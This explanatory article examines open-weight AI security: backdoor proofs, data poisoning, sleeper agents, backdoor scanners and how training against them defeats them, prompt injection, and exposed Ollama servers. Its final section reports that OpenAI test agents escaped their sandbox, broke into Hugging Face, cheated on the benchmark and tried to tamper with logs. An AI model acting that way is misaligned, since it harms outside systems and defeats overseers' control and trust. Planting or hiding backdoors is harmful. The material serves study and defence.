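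One of their two proofs applies to any model and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a step that looks for a valid signature in the small details of an application and, if it finds one, gives the answer the company wants. The bank cannot forge a signature, so under standard cryptographic assumptions it has no practical way to find even one application on which the altered model and the original differ, however many it submits. The xz backdoor similarly worked only for the holder of a private key. But this proof covers only people who query the model. Someone with the weights may be able to spot the added step, which is a reason to give inspectors more than an API.

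The other result holds even when inspectors have the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, but it applies to only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Training for both starts with randomly drawn numbers. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but plants a backdoor by secretly drawing those numbers from a rigged source. To tell the rigged numbers from properly drawn ones, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself or having several parties generate them together.

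Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not language models. Khilar recounts that researchers have since extended the theory to larger image-recognition networks and to a class of deep networks in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor. All these constructions assume that the attacker builds the weights or controls the randomness.

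Many attackers would have less control than that. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), the attacker can affect the model only by labelling some of the training examples as triggers. Suppose the attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach the model the secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. A defender who obtains 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, it was also too hard for the attacker's model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, and when it was hard, both stayed at chance.

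The proof therefore rules out unbreakable protection for this kind of attack, but it assumes the defender starts with a good deal of information. Kaneko points out that the weights alone don't provide examples of the trigger, and an attacker can make those examples rare. The argument also assumes, following Kerckhoffs, that the training procedure is public, which a release of weights alone doesn't include.

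### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

Researchers have planted backdoors in language models by much cruder means. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave in response to a cue, such as a particular year stated in the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a range of safety training methods then failed to remove the behaviour. A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, has since done better. It disturbs the model's internal activity while training it to behave well. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this improved removal in the models tested, even when the defender did not know the trigger.

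Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the training data an outsider would need to control. Models learn largely from the public web, so an attacker could publish poisoned pages and wait for a developer to collect them, much as Jia Tan contributed code to a project that accepted it. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

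Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

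The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because it is easy to measure during training. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The rate varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

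The attack also threatens closed models, since their developers collect text from the web too. An outsider who inspects open weights usually cannot search the training data for the poisoned documents. Even with a fully open model such as Olmo 3, the inspector would have to find a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens without knowing the trigger.

### Scanning published models for backdoors

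In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. The scanner therefore feeds the model the special markers that normally structure a chat and searches the output for suspicious phrases. It then tests whether each phrase behaves like a trigger. When a trigger is present, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner also makes use of the fact that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. It needs no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does.

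*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (about 88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These are good results, but the clean sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. False alarms matter a great deal on a public site, where backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner flagged 1% of clean models, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it caught.

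The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Output varies in models trained to write insecure code when triggered, and for these the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner does not repair the models it flags, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes discarding a flagged model as the main option.

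Another scanner sometimes gets close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner on a copy of one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases would give an inspector a clue about what to investigate, though no proof of bad behaviour.

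Khilar's method works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the fine-tuned version, measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary, and compares the results with those for several clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But it needs a clean original, so it could not find a backdoor planted during pre-training, which the original already contained. Khilar also makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. In related work, one weight-based classifier separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

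Khilar then attacked the method by adding the scanner's score to the training as a penalty. This hid the trigger in all eight models tested, and the backdoor still worked every time with no loss of normal accuracy. **The scanner fails Kerckhoffs's principle because it works only while the attacker does not know how it works.** Publishing a scanner lets other researchers find its weaknesses, as Khilar did, but it also gives attackers something to train against. Microsoft's scanner may have a similar problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that it could miss backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to near misses of the trigger.

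People who run an open-weight model can also monitor it while it works. Linear probes, like the auditor's probe for users' politics, detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an accuracy score above 99%, where 50% is chance, even when researchers built the probes without examples of the trigger. Researchers tested this only on models with deliberately planted backdoors. Other monitoring doesn't require the weights. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers backdoored an agent, a model that can use tools, to secretly send data out when the system date was in 2026. The user saw the same answer with or without the trigger, so testers who read only the answers would miss the backdoor. A monitor that checks the agent's tool calls might catch it, whether the weights are open or closed.

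### Which parts of the analogy apply to weights?

Some of the strongest arguments for the analogy are about software rather than weights. Hugging Face recommends open vulnerability scanners, fuzzing tools, agent software and decision logs. The Linux Foundation points out that an AI agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions, and argues that people should be able to inspect it too. Harnesses and inference servers consist of source code, so programmers can find and repair their faults in the usual way. The same is true of malicious code that an attacker hides in a model file to run when someone loads the model. Microsoft says ordinary malware scanning is the first defence against this.

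Linus's law holds up best for weights in testing, because many people can test identical copies of a model in different ways and compare results. They can also keep a version that works or replace one that doesn't. But they cannot yet read the weights closely enough to confirm that a model has no backdoor, or reliably correct one fault without changing anything else. Releasing the training data and code would bring models closer to open-source software, because outsiders who traced a flaw to its source could remove that source and retrain the model, if they could afford the compute.

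Public inspection also depends on people doing the work of looking for flaws. Anyone could read OpenSSL's source code, but the project had one full-time worker when the Heartbleed vulnerability came to light. The Linux Foundation concedes that "openness alone does not guarantee trust" and says AI still requires testing, safeguards, secure infrastructure and human oversight, among other things.

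## How can a system be compromised while its model works as designed?

Suppose somebody has proved that the housing charity's model has no backdoor or other fault in its weights. An intruder could still read the client files, because the other parts of the charity's system can fail in ways that engineers knew about long before language models existed.

| What fails | How it could happen at the charity | Main remedies |
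|---|---|---|
| A server accepts requests without a login | A technician opens the inference server to the internet so that staff can use it from home | Accept local connections only; put remote users behind a login or a VPN (an encrypted private connection) |
| A credential leaks | The web page's code contains the database password | Keep secrets on the server; replace any that may have leaked |
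| Software is out of date | Nobody installs a security update for the inference server | Keep a list of what is running and update it promptly |
| The system has excessive permissions | The assistant can change every client's file, although it only needs to read a few | Grant only the access that each task needs |
| Someone has tampered with a download | The technician gets the model from an imitation of the developer's page | Confirm who published the files; do not run unfamiliar programs that come with them |

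None of these remedies requires access to a model's weights, so they also apply to a system built on a closed model, although in that case the provider looks after the inference server.

### Servers and databases without a login

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, according to *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. People make this change for ordinary reasons, such as using a model on a powerful office machine from a laptop at home. But Ollama's API has no login, so anyone who can reach the server can use it.

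*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) points out that a stranger can also delete models, download new ones onto the machine, and create a version of a model with different standing instructions. The original weights would be unchanged, but the charity's caseworkers could end up reading answers from a model following a stranger's instructions.

Ollama's developers recommend adding a proxy, a separate program that checks who sent a request before passing it on. Users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023. Volunteers wrote working code for one, but the developers turned it down, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*. LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, calls this negligence because most people who run Ollama are not network administrators and will not set up a proxy. It compares Ollama to the database MongoDB, which once accepted outside connections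 without a login. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms.

Ollama's developers could fairly answer that their software, unlike MongoDB at the time, accepts no outside connections until someone enables them. Still, the dispute complicates the argument that outside scrutiny improves security. Because Ollama's code is open, outsiders could see the gap and write a fix, but they could not make the developers adopt it.

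In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention for its open-weight R1 model. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, needed only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services, and anyone who opened it had full control over its contents. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it, and Wiz did not report any evidence that someone else had copied the data. The database lacked an access check, a flaw that studying R1's published weights would not have revealed.

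Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, made a similar mistake with less serious results. The content management system (CMS) that stored material for its website treated every uploaded file as public unless someone marked it private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Many were unused images and logos, but some described an unreleased model. Anthropic attributed the lapse to "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that it did not involve customer data or AI systems. The failed layer was the website's file storage, which keeping the weights secret did not protect.

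### Credentials in the wrong place

A credential, such as a password or an API key, lets whoever holds it act as its owner. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its founder had AI write all of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how, in January 2026, researchers found a key to Moltbook's database in the web page that every visitor loaded.

Supabase, which supplied Moltbook's database, expects that key to be public, because rules inside the database should determine which records a visitor can see. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the key gave access to everything, including 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Some of the messages contained keys to OpenAI's API, so the damage could have spread to accounts at a company that had no part in the mistake. OpenAI's closed models would have worked normally for anyone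 who presented a valid key.

Moltbook's first repair stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables, but strangers could still edit posts. Wiz and Moltbook's maintainer needed several more repairs and about another hour and a half to close the remaining gaps. Securing a database does not cancel keys that someone has already copied, so the owners of those keys have to replace them.

Someone can also misuse a credential without seeing it. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, a survey for the security company Intruder, Marr found open Ollama servers that passed requests to 518 paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. A stranger could use these models under the owner's account, even if the owner used no open-weight model. People look for such servers. Stevens (2026), a security researcher, reports in *How many states are there in the United States?* that decoy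 servers kept receiving the question in the title, which Stevens interprets as a search for open models to use, not necessarily to attack.

### Software without the latest update

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security advisory from May, describes a vulnerability in the inference server Ollama that closely resembles Heartbleed. A file of model weights includes a record of how much data it contains. Ollama did not check this record against the file's true length, so a file that recorded too large a size could make the server copy whatever lay next to it in memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations among the data that might leak. An attacker who could reach the server did not need to log in. Because the flaw was in the server, the attack could work even if the model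 had no flaws.

Ollama's developers had already fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, which came out on 25 February, nearly ten weeks before Cyera's announcement (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). Operators who updated promptly were protected before most people had heard of the problem. Cyera advised everyone else to update, block outside access, and replace any secrets that an exposed server might have held.

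By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to the NVD entry and Ollama's documentation, so the flaw was dangerous mainly where someone had changed that setting. The advisory states that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, which would have put far more installations at risk.

Many operators do not update promptly. Roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers that LeakIX found were running versions with a serious flaw from 2024. Marr's team sampled installations of another AI tool and found that more than 90% had serious known vulnerabilities. When the team looked again a week later, someone had discovered a new flaw overnight, and none of the installations had a patch for it. A new flaw can expose even a diligent operator, which is a good reason to restrict access first. LeakIX argues that a login does not prevent flaws in the software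 behind it but does keep strangers from reaching them.

### Imitation models

Even when a developer releases a sound model, users can download a malicious imitation instead. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (May 2026) described an imitation of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released. The imitation's page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a program that came with the files. On Windows, the program fetched software that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it.

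By then the imitation had reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two predictable patterns. Nobody knows how many people ran the program, but the number is probably far below 244,000. The fake likes are also worrying because users may take a model's popularity as a sign that other people have checked it.

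The security failure was in how the files were delivered. A scanner that looks for backdoors in weights would have missed the attack, because the harmful code was in a separate program. Users can reduce the risk by following the link from the developer's own website and opening unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the program on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it instead of trying to clean it, and replace every credential stored on it.

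This kind of attack exploits the habit of downloading models, so open release creates an opportunity that a closed model behind an API does not. But attackers imitate other software too. HiddenLayer found that the attack shared infrastructure with an earlier campaign on npm, a public library of code packages, and thinks the two may be linked. A company that uses only closed models may still build its application with packages from npm.

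### Excessive permissions

Permissions determine how much harm follows from the other failures. A charity's assistant needs to read only the names and dates in a caseworker's files to tell her which clients have a court date. Giving it an administrator's password is quicker, but then anyone who gains control of the assistant can read, change or delete all the charity's files.

Marr found examples of this on platforms that companies use to build AI agents. One open installation of Flowise, one such platform, displayed a list of the credentials it held. The list did not reveal the passwords themselves, but a visitor might have been able to make the agent use them. Marr also found tools that could write files and run code on the server. Only 92 of more than 2,650 Flowise installations on the internet exposed their agents' workflows, and these included systems in government and finance.

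The charity could limit the damage by giving the assistant only the access that the caseworker using it has. It could leave out tools the assistant doesn't need and require a person to approve certain actions, such as sending a file to an outside address. It could also restrict the inference server's access rights. LeakIX reports that most people run Ollama with full administrator rights inside a container, a partly isolated environment, and that an intruder can often get from there to the rest of the machine.

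### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a borderline case because it depends on both a weakness in the model and the system's permissions. It occurs when someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

Suppose a landlord sends the charity a letter about a former tenant, with a line in tiny type instructing any AI system that reads it to look up the tenant's new address and email it to the landlord. A caseworker asks the assistant to summarise the letter. The application combines the charity's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the letter into a single text, and the model may not reliably distinguish the charity's instructions from those in the letter.

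The attack works only if the model obeys the line and the assistant can both find the address and send email. Further training may make the model less likely to obey. The charity can stop this particular attack, whatever the model does, by not letting the assistant send email. Published weights help with the model's obedience, since researchers can study why a model obeys planted text and train it not to. Attackers can use the same access to search for wording the model will obey.

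SentinelLABS uses the term more broadly. In one of its examples, a stranger finds an exposed assistant that can search a company's documents, and asks which API keys the code mentions. The model correctly answers a plain question, so the stranger doesn't have to trick it. A login would have prevented the leak, so this is better understood as a failure of access control.

An attack on Moltbook's users could have exploited several weaknesses at once. Because anyone could edit posts, an attacker could have inserted instructions into text that thousands of agents read. Wiz confirmed that posts could be edited by changing one to a harmless test message. Whether a real attack succeeded would have depended on how readily the agents' models followed the inserted instructions and what the agents' owners had allowed them to do.

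The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a related weakness in Nvidia's software for running agents. One way of connecting NemoClaw to Ollama on Windows left the API without a login, and a malicious web page could have used it to plant lasting instructions in the user's local model. The model would have received them the same way it receives its operator's instructions, so even a model that ignored every suspicious letter would have followed them. The fix is again to change the server's settings.

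### How many servers are exposed?

The largest published study of open Ollama servers is by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet by scanning it. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts (computers reachable at an internet address) in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were seldom online. About 36% appeared only once and produced less than 1% of the observations. Hosts seen more than 100 times made up only 13% (about 23,000) but produced nearly 76% of the observations. SentinelLABS considers these persistent hosts the main risk, since an attacker can return to a server that stays online. About 5,000 hosts had both high availability (reachable 87% of the time on average) and extensive capabilities.

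More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, meaning that their models could generate requests for other software to carry out, such as running a search or changing a file. SentinelLABS rates the combination of tools, internet exposure and a missing login as the most severe risk it found. But the share of hosts through which an intruder could reach other systems is probably well below 48%, because the tool-calling label describes only the model. With Ollama, the program that sends the question normally supplies the tools, so a stranger who connects directly to the server doesn't automatically get access to the owner's tools.

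The study also found that 22% of hosts could process images, which can contain planted instructions just as letters can. At least 201 hosts ran standard instructions written to remove a model's safety limits. The researchers could count only the instructions visible to them, so there may be more such hosts.

The owners were scattered, but most had chosen similar models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, in that order, however the researchers counted. Nearly half the hosts used the same compressed format, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on an ordinary machine. A flaw in how that format handles certain text could therefore affect many servers at once. Public inspection could be especially valuable because one discovery about a popular model would be relevant to thousands of operators. Reaching them would be difficult, because the researchers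 could not classify the networks of between 16% and 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, and nobody can update someone else's server remotely.

Other counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 5,000 to 300,000, mainly because researchers count different things. A scan lasting many months includes every host that appears even once, while a one-day scan includes only those online at the time. Home internet providers also reassign addresses, so one computer may look like several hosts over a year.

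Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts from one day in September 2025. More than half were on one Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there offered at least 49 services. No host at Hetzner, a German provider, offered more than 26. Censys suspected that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that researchers put online to observe attackers. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. Censys then asked the models on these hosts two harmless questions, and about 1,500 hosts answered at least one.

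The search method affects the count too. Programs connect to a server through a numbered port, and more than a quarter of the Ollama servers that Censys found were not on the usual one, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. But an open port does not prove that there is a model behind it. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counted an exposure only if the server software gave a recognisable response and there was further evidence of a model. It confirmed only one exposed Ollama server, but it studied devices at the edges of networks, mostly routers, where few people would run a model.

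Changes in method also make it hard to measure growth. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, that had returned 1,139 hosts in September 2025. In April 2026 it returned more than 25,000, but some of the increase probably came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. Censys found that exposures of AI tools in general rose by more than 60% over nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*), which is probably a better guide to the trend.

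Cyera's figure of about 300,000 is the highest for Ollama alone, but its advisory does not explain how the company reached that number. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) gives a similar total, 320,102, but for public services running any of 15 kinds of software. A figure near the low end comes from the security company Rapid7, which looked at 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026, described by Cornelißen (2026) in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

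| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marr | Ollama servers, found mostly through AI-related web addresses | Over 5,200, of which 1,652 had no login |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7 | Open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| LeakIX | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| Censys | Ollama hosts on one day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
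| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | Ollama hosts listed by Shodan in April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Every Ollama host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Cyera | Ollama servers on the internet, no method given | About 300,000 |

A server can be reachable without having been breached, because it may hold nothing private or nobody may have done more than look at it. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama and similar servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of those addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of all requests were for information such as lists of models and version numbers.

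Rapid7's scan is the most direct evidence of what happens to real servers. A model that an outsider adds to an Ollama server appears in the server's model list. The lists on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) contained signs of outside access. Of those 4,209 lists, 3,091 included entries that looked like markers, some with the server's own IP address in the name. Someone had loaded models from a bare IP address on 1,817 servers.

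These traces suggest that strangers had altered the servers, but not that they had read anyone's data. A stranger who only used an existing model would leave no new entry in the list, so strangers may also have used some of the remaining 45%. An operator who finds an open server should therefore close it, check for unfamiliar models, and replace any secrets the server held.

### What is a better model worth?

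A simple calculation can show how much the charity would gain from a model without flaws. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the yearly chance of a breach of the client files is 1% through a flaw in the model, 5% through an exposed credential, and 4% through an unpatched server. Suppose also that these risks are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more or less likely.

The charity avoids a breach only if none of the three failures occurs. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.903, so the yearly risk of a breach is 9.7%. If public inspection led to a perfect model, the chance of avoiding a breach would rise to 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, and the risk would fall to 8.8%, a drop of less than one percentage point.

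If the model flaw instead carries a 20% risk, the chance of avoiding a breach is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.730, and the total risk is 27%. Removing the flaw still leaves 8.8%, but now eliminates about two thirds of the risk. How much a better model reduces risk therefore depends on the model's share of the total risk.

That share depends heavily on what the system allows the model to do. An assistant that answers questions from a few public leaflets has little to leak, even if it is easy to mislead. An agent that reads strangers' letters, searches client files and sends email might be much closer to the 20% case, because a prompt injection that exploits the model's weakness can lead directly to a breach. Charities and companies that give their models more tools therefore have more to gain both from research on published weights and from restricting those tools.

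Suppose the charity blocks outside access, cutting the server risk from 4% to 1%. With the risk from a model flaw still at 1%, the total falls to 6.9%, a bigger improvement than a perfect model would bring. The risks are not actually independent, since a missing login, for instance, makes every unpatched flaw in the server easier to exploit. The calculation also treats all breaches as equal, although a leaked list of tenants fleeing violent partners is worse than a leaked draft of a blog post.

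### Risks that self-hosting removes

Running an open-weight model on one's own computers also removes risks, so considering only badly run servers can make open weights look worse than they are. If the charity uses a closed model through an API, the provider receives its caseworkers' questions and any client records the application adds. The provider may keep this data in logs, which may leak.

The chats exposed in DeepSeek's database, for example, came from its own hosted service. Someone running a downloaded copy of R1 on a private machine would not have sent those chats to DeepSeek. The published weights did improve security for such users, though not because researchers could inspect the weights. The charity would also have no provider's API key for a thief to steal.

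Data can still leak when a model runs on a private machine. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded Ollama's network traffic and identified three ways this could happen: an API without a login, a setting that makes the server reachable from other machines, and usage reports sent by the chat program. Users can address all three, but only if they know about them.

In this made-up example, the charity has a 4% risk from unpatched software if it runs its own server. If it used a provider instead, it would face the risk of a leak at the provider. All else equal, self-hosting is safer only if the provider's risk is above 4%. A large provider probably has more security staff than a housing charity and installs updates faster. But it also holds data from far more customers, which makes it a more attractive target and means that one mistake can expose all of them.

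Some organisations will choose self-hosting to save money rather than for security. Morgan (2026), the chief executive of Ollama, begins *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* with the example of a financial technology company that had spent 60% of its annual budget three months into a contract for a frontier model. Morgan has an obvious interest in promoting open models, but the cost is a real concern. An organisation that moves to its own server to save money may have little left to spend on maintaining it.

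The charity could instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. It would again have to send client data to an outside company and trust that company's logs and access checks. But where several companies offer the same model, as seven did with Kimi K3 when its weights came out, the charity could choose one with a good security record and switch to another after a breach without changing models.

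## What did the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show?

In July 2026 several of these ordinary failures combined in one attack on the model host Hugging Face. The attackers were AI agents running on closed OpenAI models. Hugging Face asked other closed models to analyse the attack, but they refused, so it used an open-weight model instead. Supporters of open weights soon made the attack one of their main examples, but the companies' own accounts are less one-sided.

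### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) explained that, to measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters it uses in its products and made the models less likely to refuse. Most of the later activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages.

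On 8 July, agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory. They looked for answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The next day, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers by exploiting previously unknown flaws in its dataset-processing software. They collected more powerful credentials there and used them to enter other internal systems.

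The agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the IT company noze, dates 44% of those actions to Saturday, 11 July.

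Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. Three days later the company announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its models were the attackers. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led its security team to agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and the next day the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July.

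Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. The company found no tampering with public models. However, agents copied test material into public datasets, so some private data did leave its systems. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no sign of large-scale copying in the logs does not prove that nothing else left.

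### Sorting the causes

| Kind of cause | What happened | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Flaws in Artifactory gave agents a route to the internet; flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software let them run commands | JFrog, which makes Artifactory; Hugging Face |
| Exposed credential | A public dataset contained 14 working user credentials | The account holders |
| Misconfiguration | A customer of the cloud company Modal ran an application without a login, and agents used it as a base; Hugging Face had given a shared internal account far too much access | Modal's customer; Hugging Face |
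| Missed warning | OpenAI staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May; Hugging Face's alerts did not bring a quick enough response | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
| Missing safeguard | OpenAI ran the test without its usual filters, standing instructions and monitoring | OpenAI |
| Model behaviour | Agents went beyond their task and attacked outside systems | OpenAI |

Each cause needs its own remedy. Replacing a stolen credential does not reduce the rights of the shared account. Hugging Face had meant to give that account limited access but set it up wrongly, so anyone who stole its credential became an administrator of several groups of servers. *Every credential was a read*, by the security vendor Delinea, praises Hugging Face for admitting this plainly: "we had wrongly provisioned that broker".

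Both companies also had warnings. Hugging Face's monitoring software linked the suspicious events correctly, according to Delinea, but did not escalate them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's staff traced an alert to ExploitGym on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity caused Artifactory to fail. OpenAI took the system offline, blocked one route the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading that response had not realized that the agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory. Agents found a new route to the internet on 8 July.

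### Was the infrastructure to blame, or the model?

According to noze, the most solid lesson of the intrusion "is not about AI". The intrusion became serious because of ordinary mistakes with accounts and keys, which many organisations make and a human intruder could also have used. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) that basic security hygiene cannot stop autonomous agents on its own. The evidence partly supports both views. Routine updates could not have fixed flaws that nobody had reported, so good hygiene would probably not have kept the agents off the first server. But a correctly configured shared account would have limited how far they went from there.

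OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' attack on another company partly to the software test they were taking. Weak infrastructure does not explain why they attacked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that worked longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join in.

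Training had encouraged similar conduct, so part of the cause was in the weights. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one of the prototype's training runs.

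Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. They expected the software to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

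Agents with similar opportunities made different choices, which is hard to explain by infrastructure alone. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board, described the activity as "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noticed some restraint even in the attack. Whenever the agent asked a cloud service to do something destructive, it used a setting that only simulates the action (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

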